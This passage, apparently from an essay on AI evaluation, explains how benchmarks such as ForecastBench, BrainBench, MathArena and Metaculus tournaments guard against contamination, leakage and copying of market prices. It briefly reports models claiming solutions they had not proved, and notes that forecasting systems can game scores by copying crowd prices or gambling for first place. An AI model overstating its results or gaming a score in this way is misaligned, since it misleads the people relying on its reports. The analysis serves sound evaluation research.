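Some of the 70 experiments were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have read their results. If GPT-4 had done well by remembering papers, it should have predicted these experiments less accurately than the published ones. In the working paper, the correlation between its predictions and the actual results was 0.90 for the unpublished studies and 0.74 for the published ones. Recall cannot explain the 0.90, and the comparison gives no evidence that it raised the 0.74.

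It would be a mistake to conclude that GPT-4 predicts unpublished studies better. A correlation depends on how widely the real effects vary as well as on how good the predictions are. If each prediction equals the real effect plus an independent error, the correlation is

r = s / √(s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the real effects and e is that of the errors. A correlation of 0.74 means that e is 0.91 times s, and a correlation of 0.90 means that e is 0.48 times s. So errors of the same size would produce both figures if the effects in the unpublished studies varied 1.9 times as widely.

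A difference in difficulty between the published and unpublished studies can also hide recall. Suppose a model predicts 70% of results correctly when it has not memorised them, and it has memorised 20% of the published results. It then scores 76% on the published studies. If the unpublished studies are slightly easier and it scores 76% on those too, there is no six-point gap to reveal the recall. For this reason, the new problems in GSM1k were checked to be as hard as the old ones.

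A model could also score equally well on published and unpublished studies if it was trained on the published results but does not use them. Hewitt and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to play a respondent, which may not lead it to recall the published results. If so, its score on the published studies would be a fair measure of prediction with those prompts, but asking for the results directly might produce a different score.

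### Choosing between two outcomes

Other tests require a choice instead of a number. BrainBench, introduced by Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, pairs summaries of papers published in the Journal of Neuroscience in 2023 with altered versions. The altered versions change the findings, for example from "decreases" to "increases", but keep the background and methods. Participants pick the real version. On 200 pairs, 15 language models averaged 81.4%. The 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, or 66.2% on the pairs where they rated their own expertise highest.

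The models did not write an answer. The researchers measured how surprising each version was to a model, using a quantity called perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/t) Σ log pᵢ),

where t is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the ones before it. A model that gave every token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

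Contamination is a serious worry because a model that has read the real summary will probably find it less surprising for that reason alone. The results were already public, so Luo and colleagues had to show that the models had not learned them. They first compared each text's perplexity, which measures how much it surprises the model, with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. Text that compresses badly but has low perplexity has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench summaries did not. However, where the researchers knew a model's training data, the measure gave much the same values for articles in that data as for other articles. The absence of the pattern therefore does not show that the model never read an article.

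Their second check was a version of the published-versus-unpublished comparison. Papers from January 2023 are more likely than those from October to have had an early draft online when the models were trained, but the models did no better on the January papers. In the third and most convincing check, the team trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience, leaving out preprints (drafts posted before publication) and every BrainBench item. This model still beat the experts.

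But the summaries may contain clues to the results. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the findings, so they were using the background and methods. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the models connect methods with results. However, scientists wrote these summaries after they knew the results, and may have framed the background to lead up to them. A description written before the experiment would not have this problem.

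Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, consider BrainBench easy because even a small model can exceed 80% after extra training. In their own task, both options are real. A model reads summaries, with the results left out, of two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. It then predicts which idea did better on most of the benchmarks that researchers tried them on. The test has 1,585 pairs from conference papers. Wen, Si and colleagues treat June 2024 as the training cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and at least one idea in each pair came out after that.

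GPT-4.1 got about 52% right. It got 77% after extra training on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and with a program that found and summarised older papers. The researchers asked every question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted an answer as wrong if it changed. Random guessing would score only 25% under this rule, so the 52% that GPT-4.1 got without the extra training may reflect more skill than it seems to.

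Wen and colleagues then tested the trained system on unpublished ideas. An earlier study had collected 35 new ideas for prompting language models, about half from human experts and half from an AI system, and paid researchers to carry them out. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the existing method it was meant to improve on. After they dropped ties, 33 pairs remained, and the trained system got 21 of them right (63.6%).

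That is 13 points below its score on published pairs, but 33 pairs are too few to tell whether its accuracy fell or whether it beat chance. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time, and a system with a true accuracy of 77% would get 21 or fewer about 6% of the time. The subject matter also differed, since the unpublished ideas were all about language models and the published pairs also covered robotics and computer vision. On 45 published pairs about language processing, which Wen and colleagues describe as a challenging subset, the system scored 64.4%, almost the same as on the unpublished ideas. The majority view of five experts was right on 48.9% of those pairs.

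Later work uses larger tests but still no unpublished results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas, all taken from public leaderboards. CUSP, a benchmark from Sakana AI and several research institutions, covers 4,760 scientific events and accounts for each model's training cutoff. According to a summary of the CUSP paper, *Forecasting Scientific Progress with AI*, models can pick out plausible research directions from a list but cannot reliably predict outcomes. *Can AI Predict Which Scientific Ideas Will Succeed?* (2026) adds that they struggle to predict when a line of research will reach a conclusion. High scores for choosing between two options may therefore overstate how much a model could help a scientist who has no list of options.

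### Guessing that the treatment works

Researchers usually test treatments they expect to work, and they are often right. If 80% of the treatments in a collection work, a model that always predicts success gets the direction of the effect right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the subject. *The AI interviewer* cites a test in which models predicted the results of 276 economics field experiments with about 78% accuracy, which means little without knowing how accurate the obvious guess would have been. In another test it cites, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. There is usually no obvious guess for an interaction. Both tests also used existing studies, so the models may have recalled some of the results.

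Using correlations does not remove the problem, because a forecaster can score well by knowing only the direction in which researchers intended each treatment to work. For example, half of the treatments might be meant to raise a measure and half to lower it, with real effects that average 5 points in the intended direction and have a standard deviation of 2. Predicting plus 5 or minus 5 from the researchers' intention alone would then give a correlation of 5/√(5² + 2²) = 0.93.

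Megastudies are a better test of finer judgment. A megastudy tries many treatments for the same goal, so predicting that they will all work does not help to rank them. The 2026 version of the survey research includes 15 megastudies with 606 effects. GPT-4's correlations were lower there, but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. The drop may come partly from the fact that guessing that a treatment will work no longer helps, and partly from a narrower spread of effects, which lowers a correlation even when the errors stay the same size.

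Machine learning researchers seldom publish a method that loses to an older one, so a system could often pick the winner of a published comparison by choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked whether their system relied on this by splitting their published pairs according to whether the newer idea had won. The system did about equally well on both groups. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also made little difference, but the system slightly favored longer and more complicated ideas.

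### What is already online, and what stays unpublished

All 70 survey experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. A public preregistration may state the expected direction of the result, which alone can be enough for a high score. A conference talk or its abstract can give away the result itself. The 2026 version of the study reports separately on experiments that nobody had published or publicly posted by GPT-4's cutoff. This rules out known working papers, but it is hard to be sure that no trace of a result was online. CASP is less exposed to this kind of leak because a slide that could reveal that a message raised support by four points could not easily give the positions of thousands of atoms.

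Some studies call experiments "unseen" when they were only left out of fine-tuning. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on responses from past experiments and tested them on experiments left out of that training. All 210 experiments in their collection were openly available, so the original models may have already read about the test experiments.

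The reason a study is unpublished may also make it differ from published ones. Some studies are unpublished because they are recent, but others may have found no effect. A collection with many of the latter would have a narrow spread of effects, and a model that guessed that treatments work would score poorly on it. A model could therefore do worse on unpublished studies than on published ones even if it had not memorised any published results. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the experiments before anyone knows the results and keeping all of them.

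The 35 unpublished machine-learning ideas come close to this, because researchers carried them out to see whether they would work, and the set includes the ones that failed. Each idea took an average of 103 hours, so producing the 33 usable questions took about 3,600 hours of expert work. CASP doesn't need this extra work because biologists solve the structures for their own purposes.

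## How do forecasting tests use the future as the answer key?

A question about next month's inflation rate has no answer yet, so nobody has to keep the answer secret, as researchers do in First Proof and CASP. Researchers collect models' forecasts, wait for the outcome, and score the forecasts against it.

A forecast in these tests is usually a probability, such as a 70% chance that a government will fall by June. A good forecast requires judging how often such things happen and what is different this time. It also requires recent news, because the government may have lost its majority in the six months since the model's training data ended. Most systems therefore search the web before they answer. This is fair in a live test, since everything they find was public before the event.

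Live tests differ in how models get the news. FutureX, which began in 2025, tests agents, which decide for themselves what to look up. Prophet Arena, from the same year, gives models news that its organisers have collected. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one forecasting system, argues that supplying the news makes the task much easier, because search is arguably the most important part of it. But supplying the news also helps to isolate judgement, because a system that does its own searching can score higher by having a better news source rather than a better model.

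### A live test, step by step

The organisers first write questions that will each have one clear answer, and give each a deadline and a named source for the answer. In spring 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus asked for the average American price of a gallon of regular gasoline in April, and later took the answer, $4.103, from the government's energy statistics.

They then collect forecasts and freeze them at a deadline. In Metaculus's tournament for AI bots, a question stays open for an hour and a half, while other tests allow a day or more. After the deadline, they wait for the outcomes, which takes a week in the quickest cases and years in the slowest.

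A question resolves when its answer becomes known and the organisers record it, after which they can score the forecasts. Resolution can go wrong. Metaculus had to annul 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament. Paleka and colleagues note that the betting site Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially, and that an automatic system in some of their own earlier work got 1–5% of resolutions wrong.

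### The Brier score

The most common score is one that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes/no question, the Brier score is

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

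Forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Suppose the true probability is q and the forecaster states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q. If the true probability is 0.8, a forecaster who says 0.8 can expect a score of 0.16. Saying 1 raises the expected score to 0.20, and saying 0.5 raises it to 0.25.

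The term q(1 − q) is the expected Brier score of a forecaster who knows an event's true probability, q. It is 0.25 for a coin toss but only 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance, so Brier scores on different sets of questions are not comparable. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who correctly predicts whether each rare event will happen, but says 0.5 on all the coin tosses, scores 0.125. Another who gives every rare event a 5% chance, but averages 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the coin tosses, scores about 0.1 and looks better.

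The derivation concerns the expected score, but a developer may care more about coming first. Suppose the answers to a hundred questions all depend on one election with two equally likely outcomes. An honest forecaster answers 0.5 to every question and scores 0.25. A gambler picks a winner, answers every question with 0 or 1 to match, and scores a perfect 0 if the pick is right or 1 if it is wrong. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest forecaster's, but the gambler has a 50% chance of a perfect score. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models gamble like this. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess cannot determine the whole result.

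### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, a research group, runs a live benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting competitions. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, describe how a program adds questions to it every night from two kinds of source:

- **Market questions** come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people bet on events or forecast them.
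- **Dataset questions** come from templates that the program fills in from public data on armed conflict, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date.

For each dataset question, forecasters give separate probabilities for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. In the original design, the organisers released 1,000 questions every two weeks, and AI developers had 24 hours to return forecasts, which was too little time to answer by hand. Half of the questions combined two others. For example, a forecaster might have to estimate the chance that a recession and record share prices both occur, which is lower than the two separate chances would suggest.

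The human forecasts date from July 2024, when members of the public and 39 superforecasters answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters clearly beat the best model. Even with news searches, the best models did about as well as the public's median forecast.

Models have improved steadily since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, and found that the best models had overtaken the public. The institute's later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the gap with superforecasters had narrowed to 0.017, and put the likely date of parity at November 2026.

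In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, has several models forecast, and uses another model to review their reasoning and settle on a probability. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The figures for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were 14–16%. Failing to find a difference in these tests does not show that there is none.

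The Institute also reported that 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table of dataset questions. Those questions suit machines because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before. On market questions, which more often concern one-off events, Cassi's system was the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters. In August it led them by 76.6 to 75.6 on the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define this index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100.

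The AI systems in this comparison answered questions two years later than the superforecasters did, and the questions were different. The Institute therefore adjusts each score for difficulty, which on market questions means subtracting the market's own Brier score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data and code, gives the figures for both. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that had resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's system has an adjusted score of −0.0220 on its later set of questions.

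Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with forecasts people made in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the Institute lists the same weakness among its caveats. The old data could favour either side. The superforecasters would probably beat the markets by less today if markets have become more accurate since 2024, but their old margin is too low if they have improved, perhaps by using AI themselves. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the old forecasts.

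Changes in leaderboard scores over time can also be misleading. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed. According to Dominus, the conversion to the Brier Index uses the average difficulty of all the market questions, which had risen.

### Copying the crowd

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar trades at 36 cents, the price implies that traders see about a 36% chance of the event. These prices are often good forecasts, so a model can look skilful by repeating them. This differs from contamination because the price does not contain the answer, but it makes the claim that a model matches human forecasters partly circular.

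ForecastBench was originally especially open to copying. Until a market question was resolved, the organisers scored forecasts by their distance from the crowd's latest forecast. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system could match the crowd's forecast by looking it up, without using any judgement of its own. The organisers also gave the superforecasters and most of the AI systems the market price from ten days before the deadline.

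The Institute runs some models on the same questions with and without this price. Dominus calculates that they typically scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without it, barely better than always answering 0.5, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93. These models got nearly all their skill on market questions from the price, and their adjustments to it made their forecasts less accurate.

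In August, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better on market questions than a forecaster who simply submitted the market price shown. In a stricter test of 527 sets of forecasts, Dominus found that 442 did significantly worse than the market, and that none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This test compared forecasts with the market price on the deadline, which was ten days newer and more accurate than the price forecasters saw, although Dominus describes it as a comparison with the earlier price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the deadline price.

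One anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. That alone does not prove copying, because about half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and any two competent forecasters would often agree on those.

Organisers have tried several remedies:

- **Scoring against the market.** Paleka and colleagues propose measuring how much a system improves on the crowd, in which case it can see the prices openly. ForecastBench's adjustment now does this for market questions, so copying the deadline price earns exactly zero. Dominus suggests also marking on the leaderboard what a copier would score.
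- **Withholding the price.** The Institute has a separate table for models that did not receive it, though it plans to retire this table. A system with web access could look up the price anyway.
- **Asking questions that have no market.** Dataset questions do this, but they test a narrower skill.
- **Hiding the human forecasts.** Metaculus does this in its tournaments.

Trading profits would be another measure, since a system that only copies market prices cannot make money by trading at them. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a start-up founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. Such stories are weak evidence, because people whose systems lost money have less reason to tell them.

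### Bots against professionals

The Metaculus tournaments don't rely on old human forecasts, and they keep the bots from copying the human ones. Ten people with excellent records on the site, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answer some of the same questions as the bots in the same week. In spring 2026, the Pros answered 99 of the 297 scored questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other in private. The bots answered during the last hour and a half, without seeing the Pros' forecasts.

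Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten Pros and compares the result with the combined forecast of the ten best bots. It chooses those bots by their scores on the questions that the Pros did not answer, so a bot cannot get into the team through luck on the shared ones. For a yes/no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(b/h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. If every question were of this type, an average of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did.

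| Season | Bot team's average score | Significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The Pros' lead and the improvement since spring are both so small that they could easily be chance. The spring data, for example, are consistent with anything from a Pro lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4. Individually, the Pros still have a slight edge. Four of them beat every bot in the summer, down from nine of the ten in the spring.

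Part of the bots' progress may come from better harnesses. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which search for news, then give a model a fixed prompt of about 30 lines. The best of these came second of 96 in spring 2025 but 18th of 173 a year later. Metaculus concludes that developers have learned to get more out of the models. But some of the difference may come from the models themselves, because Metaculus's best simple bot used GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten best outside bots whose makers answered a survey used the newer GPT-5.4.

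People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August a bot was leading the summer competition and AI systems held five of the top ten places. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that models could not compete with the best humans.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further, writing that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. Results from ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments support the claim that the best specialised systems equal the best people, but do not yet show that they reliably beat a team of experts.

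It is also unclear how far this success extends beyond the questions in the tests. The *AIA Forecaster* report criticizes the tests for including questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings, which matter little to most users of forecasts. Alexander wants to know whether AI can handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These are hard to mark because only one candidate wins, so nobody sees what would have happened under the other.

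### Backtests

Developers who change a forecasting system want to know right away whether it has improved, so many use a backtest, in which the system forecasts past events as if it knew nothing that happened after a chosen date. The answers are already known, but information from after that date can reach the system in several ways.

The model may have learned the outcome in training, and telling it to ignore what it knows does not work. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models cannot reliably identify which of their knowledge dates from after the chosen day. The paper's method, TimeSPEC, breaks a forecast's reasoning into claims, checks when each became known, and builds the forecast only from those known by that day. This should catch later facts stated in the reasoning, but it may not stop unstated knowledge of the outcome from influencing the forecast.

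Search can also leak answers. Google and other search engines let users restrict results to a period, but pages change without their dates changing, and an old article may appear beside new headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January–September of that year. One result, supposedly from January, mentioned the prize.

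Even correctly dated pages can reveal later events, because today's search engine chooses and ranks them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecaster searching in 2018 would probably have seen different results.

The developers of AIA Forecaster found this kind of leakage in 1.65% of their search results. The share of questions affected can be much higher, because a system may read many results for each one. If it reads 20 and leaks are spread at random, about 28% of questions will have at least one (1 − 0.9835<sup>20</sup>). Not every leak reveals the answer, so the effect on the score could be small. But in a backtest on two past rounds of ForecastBench, the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111, a gap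 that even a few revealing pages could account for. The developers also ran a live test on 64 market questions, too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

Filtering out pages that mention later events helps, but it can make the test too easy. If an article predicted the wrong outcome and its publisher later added a correction, the filter removes the whole page, so the system never sees a prediction that might have misled a forecaster at the time. It is more reliable to search only a fixed archive of pages saved before the chosen date, using a simple search program that was not trained on data from after that date.

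The choice of questions can also reveal the answers, even if neither the model nor the search leaks them. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A tester in 2025 who collects old questions with known answers can include this one only because she has already died. A model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can work out that the answer is no without knowing anything about her health. Similarly, a question from 2023 about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can be in a 2024 backtest only if the answer is yes.

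Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for a model that knew they had resolved. If a system would score 0.15 on ordinary questions but can answer a tenth of the test perfectly, its score improves from 0.15 to 0.135. That 0.015 improvement is almost as large as the 0.017 gap between the best models and superforecasters before July 2026. A comparison between two models may still be valid, since both can exploit these questions, but a comparison with people who answered before the outcome was known is not.

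Writing new questions from old news reports causes a similar problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Using such clues, even simple classifiers got more than 80% of that dataset's yes/no questions right, although it included altered versions of the questions with the opposite answer to prevent this.

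When a backtest uses questions that people actually asked at the time, Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only those for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the day of the backtest. A 2024 backtest could include a question about war in Sudan before the end of 2023, but not one about war before 2036.

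## How much do contests and papers reveal in the days after they appear?

Developers running a live forecasting test have to wait for the outcome, and a backtest can reveal it to the model. A newly set exam avoids both problems because its questions did not exist when developers trained the models, and testers can mark the answers within hours. But the questions soon reach the web and then the training data of later models, so testers have to work fast.

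### MathArena

ETH Zurich and INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, run MathArena, which tests models on mathematics contests as they take place. The MathArena team copies the problems from the official source and checks them for typing errors. It then runs each model four times on every problem, with the settings its developer recommends, and averages the results (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025, *MathArena*).

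When a contest asks only for a number or a formula, a program extracts the model's answer and compares it with the official one. A language model makes the same comparison, and a person checks any case where the program and the language model disagree. Two experts independently mark each proof in contests that require them, without knowing which model wrote it.

The team tests models between a few hours and a few days after a contest ends. A developer could in theory update a model in that time, but training on new data normally takes much longer. The leaderboard flags any model released after the contest, because its developer may have trained it on the problems.

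New contests also help show which old ones have leaked. The AIME, a qualifying exam for the American olympiad, has 30 questions a year. A model might do better on the 2024 exam than on the 2025 one because the 2024 exam was easier, so Balunovic and colleagues used human results to adjust for difficulty. If a model's 2025 score would put it in the top 5% of people, its 2024 score should do the same. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than this predicts, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, a Harvard–MIT tournament that is less famous and so probably less common in training data. For some models, leakage may have raised 2024 scores by more than these gaps show, since any model released after February 2025 could have trained on both years' exams.

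A new exam can contain problems similar to ones already online. Using OpenAI's search agent Deep Research, Balunovic and colleagues found such matches for 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, but for only one in HMMT. Most of the matched exam problems were easy ones that strong models would probably have solved anyway, so the effect on scores should be small.

### From answers to proofs

The USAMO, the American mathematical olympiad, has six problems worth seven points each and requires full proofs. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the problems to six leading models within hours of the March 2025 contest. Four experts marked the proofs. All four had been on a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one. No model averaged more than 2 points out of 42, although almost all the answers included a claim to have solved the problem.

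The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the results dismal and, in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, presented them as what happens when testers minimise the chance of a leak. But a lack of leaked answers cannot be the main explanation, because MathArena had found a month earlier that reasoning models did about as well on new answer-only contests as on old ones. The USAMO required proofs, and the models were bad at writing them. They dismissed crucial steps as trivial and assumed that a pattern in a few small cases would always hold. Many put a box around a final answer when the problem did not require one, which Petrov and colleagues trace to training that rewards final answers.

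Models that the team graded later scored higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 points, or about 25%, and a May version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 12.6. The team's papers disagree about whether Gemini was released before the problems. *Proof or Bluff?* says it was, but *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the team's later account of MathArena, gives the best score by a model released before the contest as just under 5%, which would exclude Gemini.

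A year later, on the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95% and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the month after the contest, scored 98%. Other companies' models scored much lower: Gemini 3.1 Pro got 74%, DeepSeek-v4-Pro 61% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%. On the 2025 Putnam, a contest for American undergraduates, the official jury marked the models' proofs. A DeepSeek model in a harness scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

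### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has the same format as the USAMO. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of its six problems and scored 28 of the 42 points. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took two to three days.

In 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think read the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems in ordinary language and solved five of them within the contestants' limit of 4.5 hours per session. This earned 35 points, enough for a gold medal, according to Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). Google had given the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general tips on the IMO. OpenAI's experimental model solved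 the same five problems under the contestants' rules, without the internet or other tools. OpenAI had not officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

Publicly available models did far worse on the same problems. In MathArena's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.3 points and GPT-5, which the team added later, averaged 16, three short of a bronze medal. Even these scores depended on letting each model write 32 proofs per problem and choose the best one. One judge who looked at some of the raw proofs thought the scores would otherwise have been below 10%.

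Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that researchers learned little about progress from the gold medals. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team and rated the six problems 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. The two companies' systems solved every problem except the one rated 50, so any system whose limit lay between 25 and 50 would have got the same score. An earlier version of Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before.

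The solutions to the easiest problem, which involves covering a triangle of points with lines, show how the systems differed from people. People can see that if there are four or more lines, one of them must run along a side of the triangle. They remove that line, which leaves a smaller triangle, and repeat until only three lines are left. The two systems needed paragraphs of algebra for this step. Epoch AI was more impressed by their reliability, since each system had only one submission per problem and made no logical errors in the five proofs.

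In July 2026, AI systems got full marks at the maths Olympiad for the first time. One was dots-note-3.0, made by the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that it is the lightest model in its family. Huawei announced a perfect score for its system Celia in the same week. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam, and had to answer within a time limit. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks.

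An easier exam is unlikely to explain the rise from 35 to 42. The score needed for a gold medal fell from 35 in 2025 to 29 in 2026, which suggests that people found the 2026 exam harder.

### When models reach full marks

A perfect score shows that a system can meet an exam's demands, but not how far it could exceed them. Deedy Das, an investor, wrote on LinkedIn that he had tried four other systems on the 2026 IMO problems and that all scored a perfect 42. The exam cannot rank these systems or show any improvement in 2027. A system can also get a perfect score without being fully reliable. One with a 90% chance of solving each problem would solve all six about half the time (0.9<sup>6</sup> = 0.53).

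Contests in other subjects are reaching the same point. At the 2025 world final of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for university teams, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11.

High scores also make it harder to detect contamination. GPT-5.5 scores 97% on the 2026 AIME, so it could score at most 3 percentage points higher on an older exam that it had memorised.

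Contests that the best models have mastered can still test small or cheap models. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), by the coding-tool company Cline, reports a gold-level score on the 2026 IMO at that price. Cline warns that with so few problems, a small change such as a different prompt or another attempt can shift the score.

MathArena has also built harder tests from old contests. For one called Apex, the team searched major 2025 contests and chose 12 problems that no leading model could solve that August. By May 2026 the best score was 80%. That score may reflect exposure to the problems as well as skill, because they had been public for at least eight months and newer models could have trained on them.

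### Fixing the entries first

Some contests make developers submit their systems before anyone outside the contest sees the questions, so that the systems can't be trained on them. The AI Mathematical Olympiad prize does this on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Kaggle runs the entries without internet access on 50 unpublished problems, each with a whole-number answer. The winning team solved 29 problems in the first round, in 2024. A team from NVIDIA won the second round in 2025 with 34, on problems the organisers had made harder. The problems already exist when developers submit their entries, so the contest depends on the organisers to keep them secret.

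The K Prize, a programming contest, closed entries to its first round in March 2025, then built the test from issues that users reported on the code-sharing site GitHub after that date. The questions could not have leaked before entries closed because they had not been written. The winner solved only 7.5% of them, while the best systems at the time scored about 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a similar public benchmark that OpenAI later abandoned.

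That gap is too large to blame on contamination alone. K Prize entries had to run offline on limited hardware, which ruled out the largest models, and the new issues may have been harder than the old ones. To separate these causes, a tester would have to run the same system under the same conditions on both sets of issues.

### Turning a theorem into a question

Researchers publish new mathematics every day, so a test built from papers does not have to wait for the next contest. But most theorems are statements to prove, and a program cannot easily grade a proof written in ordinary language. Test builders therefore look for theorems they can turn into questions with short answers.

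Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025) show in *RealMath* how few theorems are suitable as test questions. Their software extracted 14,747 theorems from about 4,000 papers. A language model then picked out the 407 that state a single exact answer, such as a formula for the number of objects of some kind, and turned 401 of them into questions. Another check removed questions that were easy to guess or whose answers appeared in the accompanying text, which left 280, or 1.9% of the theorems.

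The first filter removes most kinds of mathematical result. If the result is that some quantity is less than ½, a model could answer "less than 1", which is true but weaker, and a marking program would have to determine whether to accept it. A theorem that something exists may not specify what it is. And if a paper proved that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture about the limits of computation, a question asking whether P equals NP would not test the proof, which is the achievement.

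Even a suitable theorem loses its proof. One of the examples in *RealMath* is about permutations, which are reorderings of the numbers from 1 to n. The theorem says that when n is even, the number of "shallow, 123-avoiding centrosymmetric" permutations is

n²/4 + 1.

A model could count them for n = 2, 4 and 6, get 2, 5 and 10, and find the quadratic formula that fits. It would get full marks without proving, as the mathematicians had to, that the formula holds for any larger n. Models lost points on the USAMO for making the same leap from small cases.

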